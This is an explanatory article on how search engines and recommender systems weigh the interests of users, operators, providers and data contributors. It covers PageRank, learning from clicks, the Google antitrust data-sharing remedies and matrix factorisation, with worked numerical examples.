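# Whose interests search and recommendation systems encode, and how that research led to the idea of aligning systems with their data contributors

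## What does it mean to say that a ranking encodes someone's interests?

A search engine answers a query with a list of items, usually web pages, with those that seem to fit best at the top. A recommender system needs no query. It uses stored records about the person looking and about other people to choose the next song, the posts in a feed or the products at the foot of a shopping page. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) calls the need for a query the most straightforward difference between the two, and adds that search results tend to be much less personal. But search engines now tailor results so much that they can be counted as recommender systems too, according to *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019). A "ranking system" is software that orders items for a person, so the term covers both. Search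 pages may now also show a written answer alongside the ordered list. In a month of browsing by 900 American adults, about six in ten visited a search page with an AI-generated summary, according to Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025).

The organisation that runs the system, its operator, gathers training data, meaning records of what people linked to, clicked on, rated or wrote. Software extracts patterns from these records and uses them to arrange the lists. The operator also picks an objective, which is the quantity that training tries to maximise, such as the chance of a click or the minutes a person spends watching. Two operators with identical records but different objectives could produce quite different lists. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) write in *What are you optimizing for?* that early recommenders often had clicks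 as their objective, and so favoured items with attention-grabbing titles regardless of their content.

Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe the common form of a ranking system as a function *f*(*u*, *i*, *R*) that returns a number for a person *u*, an item *i* and the stored record *R* of who clicked, rated or bought what. The system orders items by that number. In the simplest case, the number estimates how much the person will like the item, so if *u* rated item *i* at least as high as item *j*, then *f*(*u*, *i*, *R*) should be at least as high as *f*(*u*, *j*, *R*). That condition can fail once the operator also raises some items because they earn more or because a new seller needs a chance. The number then reflects more than the person's own tastes, and a ranking encodes interests in the narrow, almost literal sense that its order depends on whose preferences went into the number and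 with what weight.

### The parties and where they collide

*Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Burke and Abdollahpouri, 2017) sorts the parties to a recommendation into consumers, who receive it; providers, who supply or stand behind the items; and the system, the platform that brings the other two together and benefits from doing so. Providers can be hotels, musicians, shops or publishers of web pages.

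Their interests can easily conflict. On a dating site, the best outcome for a member is to meet someone right away and never come back, while the operator's business depends on members who return. In search, the interests of operators and item providers conflict. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* cites an analysis from March 2025 in which Google users who saw an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites than users who did not. Questions that produce a summary may need fewer clicks anyway, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. But when a reader is content with the summary and doesn't click through, the publisher loses a visit.

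Hotel booking sets all three parties against one another. The guest wants a low price, the hotel wants a high price and a low commission, and the booking site wants the highest commission at which the guest still books. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe a method that a researcher named Nguyen tested on hotel data from the travel company Expedia, and here one can read the compromise off the formula. Each hotel's contribution to the objective is

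log *s* + α log *p* + β log(*m*/*p*)

where *s* is the hotel's estimated relevance to the guest, *p* is the price, and *m*/*p* is the site's commission as a share of that price. With α and β at zero, relevance alone decides the order. Raise β and the hotels that pay a larger commission climb. Nguyen's method learned β from the data, with a penalty that grew as more pairs of hotels changed places relative to the relevance-only list. On the Expedia data it traded bookings against margin better than a model built on hand-written business rules.

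Users may not notice much when a ranking favours profitable items. In a simulation from the same article, researchers took MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, gave each film an invented profit averaging $2, and moved profitable films up the top-ten list as long as the predicted rating stayed above 4.5 out of 5. Average profit per user rose from slightly over $2 to over $3, with very little loss of accuracy. That run assumed that everybody buys something from the list. In another run, the chance of a purchase fell with the predicted rating, from 10% for a film at 5 to about 2% for a film at 4. Profit still rose above its starting point, but lowering the cut-off below about 4.5 reduced it, because the less suitable films lost more sales than their margins made up. The profits and the buyers were invented, so the results are weak evidence about any actual shop. But two studies with real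 consumers, one of them a field test by email newsletter, also found higher revenue without a significant drop in satisfaction.

In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) write that operators rarely disclose that their own commercial interests may affect recommendations. They cite Spotify as an exception. It states that it puts listener satisfaction first, but that the cost of content, or whether the company can make money from it, may influence what it recommends.

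The same article extends the scheme to people less directly involved. A songwriter earns royalties when a service recommends someone else's performance of the song. Children read the books that a system recommended to their teacher. An anti-discrimination agency has an interest in how a job site ranks vacancies. People who never use a system may also be affected by it, such as the residents of quiet neighbourhoods where, in an example from Stray and colleagues, driving directions create congestion. Anyone whose name appears in search results also has an interest, which European law recognises. *Human-Data Interaction* (2014) describes the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a search engine to remove links to data about them that has become inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. The right is not absolute, because it is weighed against other rights.

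No version of this scheme has a separate category for data contributors, the people whose links, clicks, ratings, viewing or writing the system learned from. The scheme classifies people by how a recommendation affects them, not by whether they supplied the system's data. Often this makes no difference, because the contributors are also the consumers. But a blogger whose links help a search engine rank other people's pages is neither a consumer nor a provider in that role, and the same is true of someone who closed an account years ago but whose old ratings still affect what other people see.

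### What people contribute, and what they know of it

Web authors contribute links, which a search engine can treat as a sign that the linked page is worth visiting. Nearly everyone online contributes behavioural data, such as clicks, plays, purchases and time spent. Some people also give deliberate ratings, such as stars or a thumbs-up, and some create the reviews, forum answers, encyclopedia articles and videos that the systems learn from and rank. Many people use a platform without contributing content to it. MediaCat's *More Brits are wary of social media* reports research by the UK communications regulator showing that 89% of adult internet users are on at least one social media platform, while 49% post, share or comment.

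Researchers call ratings explicit feedback and behaviour implicit feedback. As *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) explains, ratings are clear but scarce, because most people do not bother to give them. Ratings are also biased, since the people who give them tend to be more expressive. Behaviour is plentiful but hard to interpret. A click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a person who never played a song may simply never have been shown it.

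People can contribute data without knowing it. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) calls an activity legible when the people doing it know that their data is being captured. Rating a restaurant on Yelp or Google Maps is legible, but using a search engine or recommender that logs activity usually is not. The same is true of solving reCAPTCHA puzzles, where the answers also serve as labels for images. Legibility also depends on the person, since two people can click on the same thing and only one of them may know that the click is logged.

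Links and authored content fall somewhere between. An author knows that she has published a page, but she may not know that a company's crawler copied it or what the company built with the copy. A summary of the same research on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website separately lists knowledge of what the data is used for, calling it end-use awareness. Both kinds of awareness matter because people who do not know that they supply data cannot decide to withhold it.

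Some people also give behavioural data deliberately. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some of them skipped quickly past posts they disliked, or clicked on things to get more of the same. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback. Interviews with 34 active users cannot show how common the habit is, but they do show that some people use clicks to instruct the system, while others may make the same clicks without thinking.

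### Representation, benefit and control

To say that a ranking encodes teenagers' interests might mean that the data reflects what teenagers prefer (representation), that the ranking does teenagers good (benefit), or that teenagers can change the ranking (control). This division is this reference's own. The literature divides the subject in various other ways, though the 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues does treat usefulness, well-being and control as separate values.

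Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Algorithms*, give an example of a failure of representation. A child who searches for "Sven movie" probably wants *Frozen*, which has a reindeer named Sven. A search engine that learned mainly from adults might treat "sven" as a misspelling of "seven" and return *Se7en*, an R-rated film about gruesome murders. They also give an example of a failure of benefit, in which a system keeps recommending baby products after a pregnancy loss. The person's earlier searches and purchases may have accurately reflected what she wanted at the time, but the recommendations now hurt her.

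Control is hard to observe because users' sense of control can differ from how much they have. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that placebo controls, settings that change nothing, may make users more satisfied, and other research in which users failed to notice even large effects from settings that worked. A survey that asks people whether they feel in charge of their feed could therefore overstate or understate their control.

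Suppose teenagers account for most of the plays in a music service's training data, and the service's objective is to maximize the minutes people listen. It will probably predict a sixteen-year-old's taste very well and a sixty-year-old's less well, so teenagers are better represented. But a minute at one in the morning counts as much as a minute after school. If the surest way to add minutes is to follow each song with another that is hard to switch off, the service will keep the teenagers awake, and more data from them will make it better at doing so. They can do little about this. Skipping songs on purpose may change which songs come next, but it doesn't change the objective the operator chose, and the app has no setting to stop the music at eleven.

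Control and benefit can also conflict. Suppose a system can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research shows that dieting videos harm such people. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would then be reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart that person's stated wish to see the videos. People can also benefit without being represented. For example, a newcomer who has contributed nothing may get excellent suggestions based on strangers' ratings.

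### On whose behalf?

Researchers who want ranking systems to serve people better often speak of alignment, a word they took from work on artificial intelligence more broadly. Stray and colleagues (2021) describe the value alignment problem as ensuring that a system's behaviour aligns with the values of its *principal*, meaning whoever the system is supposed to act for. For recommenders, they name users, system designers and society as a whole as principals.

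The system already has several principals, and as the hotel formula shows, somebody has to set the weights, which in practice is the operator. Abdollahpouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single organisation implements any recommender, so in a trivial sense the system represents only that organisation's interests. Data contributors are on the list only insofar as they are also users or members of society, although the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent later proposed defining alignment by the control that contributors have. Two people could agree on every fact about a ranking and still disagree on whether it is aligned, because one is thinking of the person typing the query and the other of the people whose clicks and writing were used to train the system.

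## How does a search engine learn from links and clicks?

Search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages mostly by how well their words matched the query. This worked poorly when thousands of pages contained the same words, and authors could add any words they liked to their own pages. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, introduced Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). Google also scored each page by the links that other pages made to it, much as one might judge an academic article by its citations. Brin and Page called this score PageRank.

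### Links as votes

The PageRank of a page *A* is

PR(*A*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × [PR(*T*₁)/C(*T*₁) + … + PR(*T*ₙ)/C(*T*ₙ)]

where *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the pages that link to *A*, C(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*, *N* is the number of pages in the collection, and *d* is the damping factor, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. (They printed the first term without dividing by *N*, which makes every score *N* times larger and leaves the order unchanged.) Each page splits its own score equally among the pages it links to, so a link is worth most when it comes from a high-scoring page with few other links. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts with equal values and repeats the calculation until they settle.

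Brin and Page explained the damping factor with an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random and never presses the back button. At each page, she has a 15% chance of getting bored and jumping to a random page. A page's score is the share of her time she spends there. Without the jumps, a group of pages that linked only to one another would trap her and end up with all of the score.

In an example web of four pages, a newspaper links to a cycling club and a museum, the club and a new blog each link to the museum, and the museum links to the newspaper.

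| Page | Links to | Start | After one round | Settled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | newspaper | 0.250 | 0.569 | 0.394 |
| Newspaper | club, museum | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.373 |
| Cycling club | museum | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.196 |
| Blog | museum | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

In the first round, the museum receives half the newspaper's score and all of the club's and the blog's, so its new score is 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.125 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.569. The newspaper and the club each have one incoming link, but the newspaper ends with nearly twice the club's score because its link passes on the museum's full score, while the club's passes on only half of the newspaper's.

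The voters have very unequal power. If the blogger moves her link from the museum to the club, the club's score rises from 0.196 to 0.222. If the newspaper drops the museum and links only to the club, the club's score rises to 0.310.

Only people who make web pages can vote, so a person who searches every day but has never published a page has no vote. The random surfer does not represent her either, because the formula ignores which links real people follow. PageRank therefore represents the judgement of people who publish, weighted towards those whom other publishers already link to. Even in 1998, Google combined PageRank with other signals, including the words on the page and the text of the links pointing to it.

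### Two early warnings

In an appendix to the same article, Brin and Page warned about search engines funded by advertising. When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, the top results included a study of how phone conversations distract drivers. They argued that a search engine that sold mobile phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected advertising-funded engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers."

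Brin and Page thought this bias would be hard to detect because even experts struggle to evaluate search engines. An operator could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of competitors, and few people would notice. A search engine funded by advertising also has less incentive to improve its results, because the better they are, the fewer advertisements a searcher needs to find what she wants. Brin and Page concluded that the public needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and run by academics. Google became a company that same year and later began selling advertisements.

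In *Shaping the Web: Why the Politics of Search Engines Matters* (2000), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued that search engines leave sites out in two ways. An engine may not have a page in its index, the stored collection from which it draws results, or it may rank the page so low that nobody reaches it. They cited an estimate that no engine of the time indexed more than about 16% of the web. They also feared that ranking by links would favour popular, wealthy and powerful sites over small ones.

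Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that the market would fix this by letting dissatisfied searchers switch to another engine, because searchers can't notice the absence of a page they don't know exists. They asked operators to disclose their ranking rules in terms that ordinary users could understand, but recognised that disclosure also helps people who want to manipulate the ranking.

In *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias* (2006), Santo Fortunato and colleagues found that traffic was less concentrated on popular sites than a feedback loop between rankings and links would predict. In that loop, a page at the top of the search results gets more visitors, some of whom link to it, which should keep it at the top. But people search for many different things, and a specific query can bring up a page that few others link to. This partly answers the worry about small sites,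 though it doesn't help sites missing from the index.

### A click as a comparison

Clicks give searchers their own say in the ranking, but counting each click as a vote for a page works badly because people click mostly on results the engine already ranks at the top. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell, proposed treating clicks as comparisons between results.

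Suppose a person skips the first two search results and clicks on the third. Assuming she read from the top, Joachims inferred that she preferred the third result to either of the first two. He inferred nothing about the fourth result, which she may not have reached. A single click on the first result yields no preference either, so his rule yields preferences only when people skip a result and click on a lower one.

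The next step is to find a ranking function that agrees with as many of these preferences as possible. Joachims described each pairing of a query *q* and a page *x* by a list of numbers, Φ(*q*, *x*), and scored it by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the products. Say the engine uses two numbers, the match between query and summary and a link score, and gives both a weight of 1:

- First result: 0.4 and 0.8, total 1.20
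- Second result: 0.5 and 0.65, total 1.15
- Third result: 0.9 and 0.2, total 1.10

Doubling the weight on the match changes the totals to 1.60, 1.65 and 2.00. The third result now comes first, which satisfies both preferences. The new weight will also raise pages with a close match for queries that nobody has typed yet.

With thousands of preferences that contradict one another, no set of weights satisfies them all. Joachims's method, the ranking support vector machine, looks for weights *w* that make

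½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ ξ

as small as possible, on the condition that for every preference of page *i* over page *j*,

*w* · Φ(*q*, *i*) ≥ *w* · Φ(*q*, *j*) + 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0.

Each ξ measures how far the weights fall short of satisfying one preference, and *C* sets how much reducing these shortfalls matters relative to keeping the weights small.

To test the method, Joachims built an engine that collected and reordered results from Google, MSNSearch and three other search engines. About 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund used it for their ordinary searches. He fitted the ranking weights on 260 queries that had drawn at least one click. He then blended the learned ranking with a rival ranking in a single list, so that users could not tell which engine had supplied which result. Users clicked on more of the learned ranking's top results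 than Google's for 29 queries, and on more of Google's for 13. Against MSNSearch, the learned ranking won more clicks for 18 queries and fewer for 4.

These numbers are small and come from a small group, whose interests shaped the fitted weights. The weights favoured pages with German addresses and pages from CiteSeer, an archive of computer science papers. That suited computer scientists in Dortmund, but would probably have served a florist in Ohio rather badly. Joachims had learned from his users' clicks instead of web authors' links, and he included nobody else's preferences.

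### Correcting for position

The rule depends on people looking at the results they skip. Joachims, Laura Granka and colleagues checked this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). They recorded the eye movements of students using Google to answer set questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, but clicked on the first far more often.

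To test whether students chose the first result simply because it was better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed all ten for others. With the top two swapped, students still clicked more often on whichever result came first. With the list reversed, they looked further down and chose lower results more often, so position alone didn't determine their clicks. The researchers also asked judges to rate the results. About 81% of the preferences inferred from skipped results agreed with the judges, who agreed with one another about 90% of the time. Comparisons between results were therefore fairly reliable, while raw click counts mixed relevance with position, a distortion researchers call position bias.

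The operator can correct for position if it knows how often people look at each one. Joachims, Adith Swaminathan and Tobias Schnabel developed this correction in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2017). The simplest version assumes that the chance of a click equals the chance that a person looks at the position times the chance that she clicks once she has looked. Dividing each click by the chance of looking then removes the effect of position.

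For example, 1,000 people might search for the same phrase. All of them look at the top result, and 300 click on it. Only 20% look at the fifth result, and 100 click on that. The top result gets three times as many clicks. Dividing each result's clicks by the share of people who looked at it estimates how many clicks it would have drawn if everyone had looked. This gives 300/1 = 300 for the top result and 100/0.2 = 500 for the fifth. The operator can find the 20% by moving the same result between the two positions at random. If it draws 40 clicks per hundred searches at the top and 8 in fifth place, people look at fifth place 20% as often.

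The three researchers tested the correction on the search engine of an online archive of scientific papers. The corrected ranking beat the archive's hand-tuned ranking on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. It also beat a ranking learned by the same method without the correction, winning 95 queries and losing 60.

But the students in the eye-tracking study looked at the first two results about equally, so dividing clicks by the chance of looking leaves most of the first result's advantage in place. That advantage came from trust in Google's order, which an operator has to model separately. Dividing also magnifies accidental clicks in rarely seen positions. If one person in a hundred looks at a position, a single accidental click there counts as a hundred. Weighting also can't help a page that the engine never shows, because that page gets no clicks.

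### How much the clicks are worth

Search companies publish little about how they use clicks. The best public evidence comes from *United States v. Google LLC*, the antitrust case that the US Department of Justice and a group of states began in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, largely through contracts that made it the default engine in browsers and on phones. Being the default brings a search engine more queries, and therefore more clicks. In his September 2025 remedies opinion, Mehta (2025) wrote that roughly half of US queries passed through the contested defaults.

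The full opinion (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) describes some of Google's systems. One of them, Navboost, is essentially a giant table of which results people clicked on for each query. Glue extends the table to everything else on the results page, such as maps and images, and also records how long people hover over a link, their location and their type of device. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of data from users worldwide, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to receive.

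The gap is widest for unusual queries. An analysis that Mehta cited covered 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google, Bing or both over seven days. Of these, 93% were typed only into Google and 4.8% only into Bing. Both search engines have plenty of clicks to learn from when a query is common, but for a rare one Google may have a few dozen and Bing none.

It is harder to say how much Bing would improve with more data. Executives of rival firms testified that Google's data would help them, and DuckDuckGo's thought it would probably speed up their work by years, but these firms stood to receive the data. In a trial transcript from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), a lawyer asked a witness whether Microsoft's search quality would improve substantially with twice as much user data. The witness suspected it would, but would have needed an experiment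 to find out.

Google's newer RankEmbed model, which compares the meanings of queries and pages rather than just their words, uses a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed and gives better results, according to testimony in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. It was especially useful on rare queries, where a large store of clicks should matter most. RankEmbed also learns from scores that people give to search results at Google's request, so it partly encodes their judgement. Google considered using clicks and queries in the first, general stage of training its Gemini language models, but decided that the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Mehta still concluded that user data improves search at every stage, while accepting that the returns diminish beyond some point.

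The case also bears on the two early warnings. Google's advertising revenue exceeded $146 billion in 2021. Mehta's 2024 ruling described a 2020 internal Google study indicating that the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. The study suggests that Introna and Nissenbaum were right to doubt that dissatisfied searchers would discipline an operator. It doesn't show that Google did make its results worse, and Mehta called its engine the best in the industry.

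### What Google must share

Mehta treated the data as a fruit of the illegal contracts, and US antitrust law allows a court to take such fruits away. He used that reasoning to decide what Google had to share with competitors and what it could keep.

| Data | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|
| Search index | Google shares one snapshot of page addresses with basic facts, such as when it last visited each page and a spam score |
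| Glue, including Navboost | Google shares the underlying records of queries and clicks at least twice, up to a cap |
| RankEmbed | Google shares the click and query data on the same terms, and keeps the raters' scores |
| Data for training Gemini | Google keeps it |
| Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things | Google keeps it |
| Advertising data | Google keeps it |

Google also keeps its ranking models and the signals they produce. Mehta let Google keep the Knowledge Graph because most of the information in it comes from data feeds, businesses and web pages, and hardly any from clicks. The government had pointed out that shops send their opening hours to Google because that is where the customers are, but Mehta found the connection with the illegal contracts too remote. He also refused to make Google give publishers more choice over how it uses their content,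 so the web authors whose links Google used to build its first ranking gained no new control over their pages' use.

Competitors may also buy Google's search results for five years while they build their own engines. They can use these results for at most 40% of their queries in the first year, and the limit then falls.

To receive any of this, a firm must become a "qualified competitor". In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment that December, Mehta required such firms to meet data security standards, accept regular privacy audits, show that they plan to invest and compete, and pose no risk to national security. The government wanted to certify each firm once. Google asked for annual recertification, and Mehta agreed, partly because an audit might come too late for users whose data had gone to a "Qualified Competitor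 gone rogue."

### Google's objections

Google argues that rivals would be free-riding on its work. Its economist, Kevin Murphy, testified that Google would have less reason to innovate if it had to keep sharing the results with them. Google also argued that a rival could use the click data to train a language model to imitate its ranking. Mehta limited the number of disclosures partly to protect Google's incentive to innovate. But he thought that stronger rivals would push Google to improve, and that competition from chatbots would force it to keep investing. He also saw little danger of rivals copying its ranking as long as Google handed over raw records and kept its models.

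The privacy objection is harder to dismiss. In PC Gamer's *People use Google because they want to, not because they’re forced to*, Google's vice president of regulatory affairs, Lee-Anne Mulholland, warns that sharing would "risk Americans' privacy". Google benefits from this argument, but a release of search data has compromised privacy before. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified one user, a widow in Georgia named Thelma Arnold, from searches that mentioned her town and surname.

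Google must remove personal details before it shares any data. Another common safeguard is to drop queries that only a few people have typed. These are often the most likely to identify someone, but they are also the ones Google's rivals lack. Strong protection could therefore leave rivals with data about common searches, which they need least. Mehta put off setting the cap on disclosures until a technical committee could advise him on how useful the protected data would be.

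### Where the case stands

Most of the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026, for six years. Google appealed in January and submitted its main brief on 22 May. According to PPC Land (2026), Google argues in its brief that it won its position by being better, and cites Firefox as an example. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, switched its default search engine from Google to Yahoo in 2014, but users drifted away from Yahoo and Mozilla later switched back. Google also still has 80% of searches on Windows computers, where Microsoft makes Bing the default in its own browser. Both examples suggest that many people prefer Google, but they don't show how good Yahoo or Bing might have become with Google's share of the clicks.

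Google also wants the appeals court to exclude generative AI companies from the data sharing. It argues that they are succeeding "without any need to free-ride on Google's success" (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling*, 2026).

In a cross-appeal, the Justice Department and the states have asked the appeals court to consider banning Google from paying to be the default search engine, Perlman (2026) reported in July in *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*. Mehta had refused such a ban because it could badly hurt the browser and phone makers that depend on Google's payments. The states reply that Google remains free to use its earnings from old default deals to pay for new ones, according to Dreid (2026) in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

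MacRumors reported that, as of May 2026, Google had not yet had to hand over any data because the technical committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for qualified competitors. Judge Mehta had already rejected Google's request for a delay as premature because there was still little to delay. By 30 October he was complaining about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

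In July 2026 the European Commission also specified which query, click, view and ranking data Google must share with other search engines, including AI services that search the web. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) explains that the Commission had found Google's earlier offering too coarse and its licence terms too restrictive. Google has challenged this order too, again on privacy grounds. If the order stands, Google is due to start sharing the data by January 2027, according to Cybernews' *Google takes EU to court over data access* (2026).

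### The people who clicked

The American order requires Google to share searchers' data with other companies without asking the searchers. Mehta considered them as customers who deserve better search and as people whose privacy needs protection. Suppose a woman in Ohio searched Google for a rare illness and clicked on the fourth result. Once the sharing begins, a record of that search could go to Microsoft, DuckDuckGo or OpenAI, all of which Mehta expects to qualify easily. The woman might be glad to help DuckDuckGo but unwilling to help OpenAI, and the order has no procedure for asking her, whatever rights privacy law gives her elsewhere.

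## How does a recommender learn from ratings, and whose tastes does it learn best?

Without a query, a recommender usually predicts what a person wants based on what people with similar records liked. The developers of Tapestry, an early system for filtering messages, called this collaborative filtering. Tapestry's users had to choose whose opinions to follow, whereas later systems determined this from the ratings.

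### People who agreed before

*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) applied the idea to Usenet, a worldwide bulletin board with more than 8,000 discussion groups. More than 140,000 people had posted there in two weeks of January 1994, and almost everyone complained that too few articles were worth reading. GroupLens users gave each article they read a score from 1 to 5, under a pseudonym. A server predicted their scores for articles they had not opened, on the assumption that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again.

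Suppose three readers have rated the same three articles, and Ben and Chloe have also rated a fourth, which Ana has not seen.

| Reader | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 | Agreement with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | +1 |
| Chloe | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |

The last column is a correlation coefficient, which runs from +1 for people whose scores rise and fall together to −1 for people whose scores move in opposite directions. All three readers average 3 on the first three articles. Ana's scores differ from that average by +2, 0 and −2, and Chloe's by −1, +1 and 0. Multiplying Ana's difference by Chloe's for each article and adding the products gives −2. The squared differences add up to 8 for Ana and 2 for Chloe, and dividing −2 by the square root of 8 × 2 gives a correlation of −0.5.

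To predict Ana's score for the fourth article, the server takes her average and adds the other readers' differences from their own averages, weighted by agreement:

3 + [1 × (5 − 3) + (−0.5) × (2 − 3)] / (1 + 0.5) = 4.67

A plain average of Ben's and Chloe's scores would be 3.5. The prediction for Ana is higher because Ben, who shares her taste, liked the article and Chloe, who tends to disagree with her, didn't. Because the method uses differences from each person's average, a harsh grader and a generous one can count as agreeing perfectly.

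An earlier study had found very small correlations between five people's tastes in news articles. This was a problem for GroupLens, which relied on such correlations to predict ratings. Resnick and colleagues replied that a larger group might contain better-matched pairs. They also thought that two people might agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so their servers kept separate ratings for each discussion group.

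They expected predictions to improve as more people joined, but the formula suggests that some readers would gain more than others. Suppose only Dev has rated the fourth article. His agreement with Ana is just 0.1, and he scored the article 2 points above his average. Ana's prediction is then 3 + (0.1 × 2)/0.1 = 5. The weight cancels out, so the server adds Dev's full 2 points to Ana's average even though his taste has almost nothing to do with hers. A reader with common tastes will usually have a closer match than Dev is to Ana, but a reader with unusual tastes may not. Another thousand users would help that reader only if some of them had similar tastes or reliably disagreed with her.

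GroupLens also gave its users some control over their predictions. The servers posted the ratings on Usenet, so anyone could write a different prediction server that used them. A reader who disliked her predictions could in principle switch to another server and keep her ratings.

### Tastes as short lists of numbers

Comparing every reader with every other becomes slow as a service grows. Matrix factorisation avoids this by giving each person and each item a short list of numbers, called factors. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain the method, which they had used in their winning entries to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict the film ratings of Netflix customers. X's Community Notes later adapted it to select fact-checking notes. The predicted rating of item *i* by person *u* is

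μ + *b*ᵤ + *b*ᵢ + *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, *b*ᵤ is how far above or below that average this person tends to rate, and *b*ᵢ is how far above or below it this item tends to be rated. The lists *p*ᵤ and *q*ᵢ hold the person's and the item's factors, and the dot means multiplying them pair by pair and adding the products.

In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe is a critical viewer who gives 0.3 less. Before considering Joe's particular tastes, the system predicts that he will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars. If the system also uses a single factor that happens to track romance, with values of 0.5 for Joe and 0.8 for *Titanic*, it adds their product, 0.4, and predicts 4.3.

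Nobody tells the software that a factor stands for romance. It looks for the numbers that make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible over all the ratings it has:

Σ [(*r*ᵤᵢ − μ − *b*ᵤ − *b*ᵢ − *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ)² + λ(*b*ᵤ² + *b*ᵢ² + ‖*p*ᵤ‖² + ‖*q*ᵢ‖²)]

The first part is the squared difference between the actual rating *r*ᵤᵢ and the prediction. The second part penalizes large numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the software could fit the quirks of the ratings it has and predict new ones badly.

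A common way to fit the numbers is to go through the ratings one at a time and shift the numbers a little after each error *e*:

- *p*ᵤ becomes *p*ᵤ + γ(*e* *q*ᵢ − λ*p*ᵤ)
- *q*ᵢ becomes *q*ᵢ + γ(*e* *p*ᵤ − λ*q*ᵢ)

The step size γ controls how far they move. Say Joe gives *Titanic* 3.3 stars, so the error is −1. With γ at 0.1 and no penalty, Joe's factor falls from 0.5 to 0.42 and the film's from 0.8 to 0.75. Their product drops to about 0.32, which lowers the prediction from 4.3 to roughly 4.2. The two *b* terms move in the same way, though this example keeps them fixed. The software repeats the process over all the ratings until the loss stops falling.

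Joe's rating changed the film's factor as well as his own, so it slightly changes what the system predicts for other users who haven't seen *Titanic*. Researchers have since used this dependence on other people's ratings to simulate strikes in which women, minors or fans of particular films withhold theirs.

### Why some tastes count for more

The loss has one term for each rating, so someone with 1,000 ratings supplies fifty times as many terms as someone with 20. The two have equal influence on any film they have both rated, but the heavy rater affects the factors of 1,000 films.

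Suppose a service has 1,000 films and its model can use only one factor. A hundred people rate 20 films each, with two of these ratings going to each film. They rate films with happy endings one star higher than the averages predict, and films with sad endings one star lower. Three other people each rate all 1,000 films. They don't care about endings, but rate short films one star higher and long films one star lower. Half of the short films and half of the long films end happily. Ignoring the penalty, the squared errors add up as follows.

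| Group | No factor | Factor tracks endings | Factor tracks length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with 20 ratings each | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 3 people with 1,000 ratings each | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

The loss is smaller when the factor tracks length, so the system learns the taste of three people and predicts the other hundred people's ratings from averages alone. If the three had rated only 20 films each, their errors would have added up to at most 60, and the factor would have tracked endings instead. The system would then not have learned the three people's taste, however strongly it guided their choices.

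Real systems use more factors. Koren and colleagues mention 20 to 100, and in the Netflix data the most important ones matched broad divisions in taste. One separated lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience from serious films with strong female leads, and another separated quirky independent films from formulaic mainstream ones. The remaining factors may not be enough to represent every rarer taste. Adding more helps only up to a point, because a system with 40 factors has to estimate 40 numbers for each person, even someone who has given only 20 ratings.

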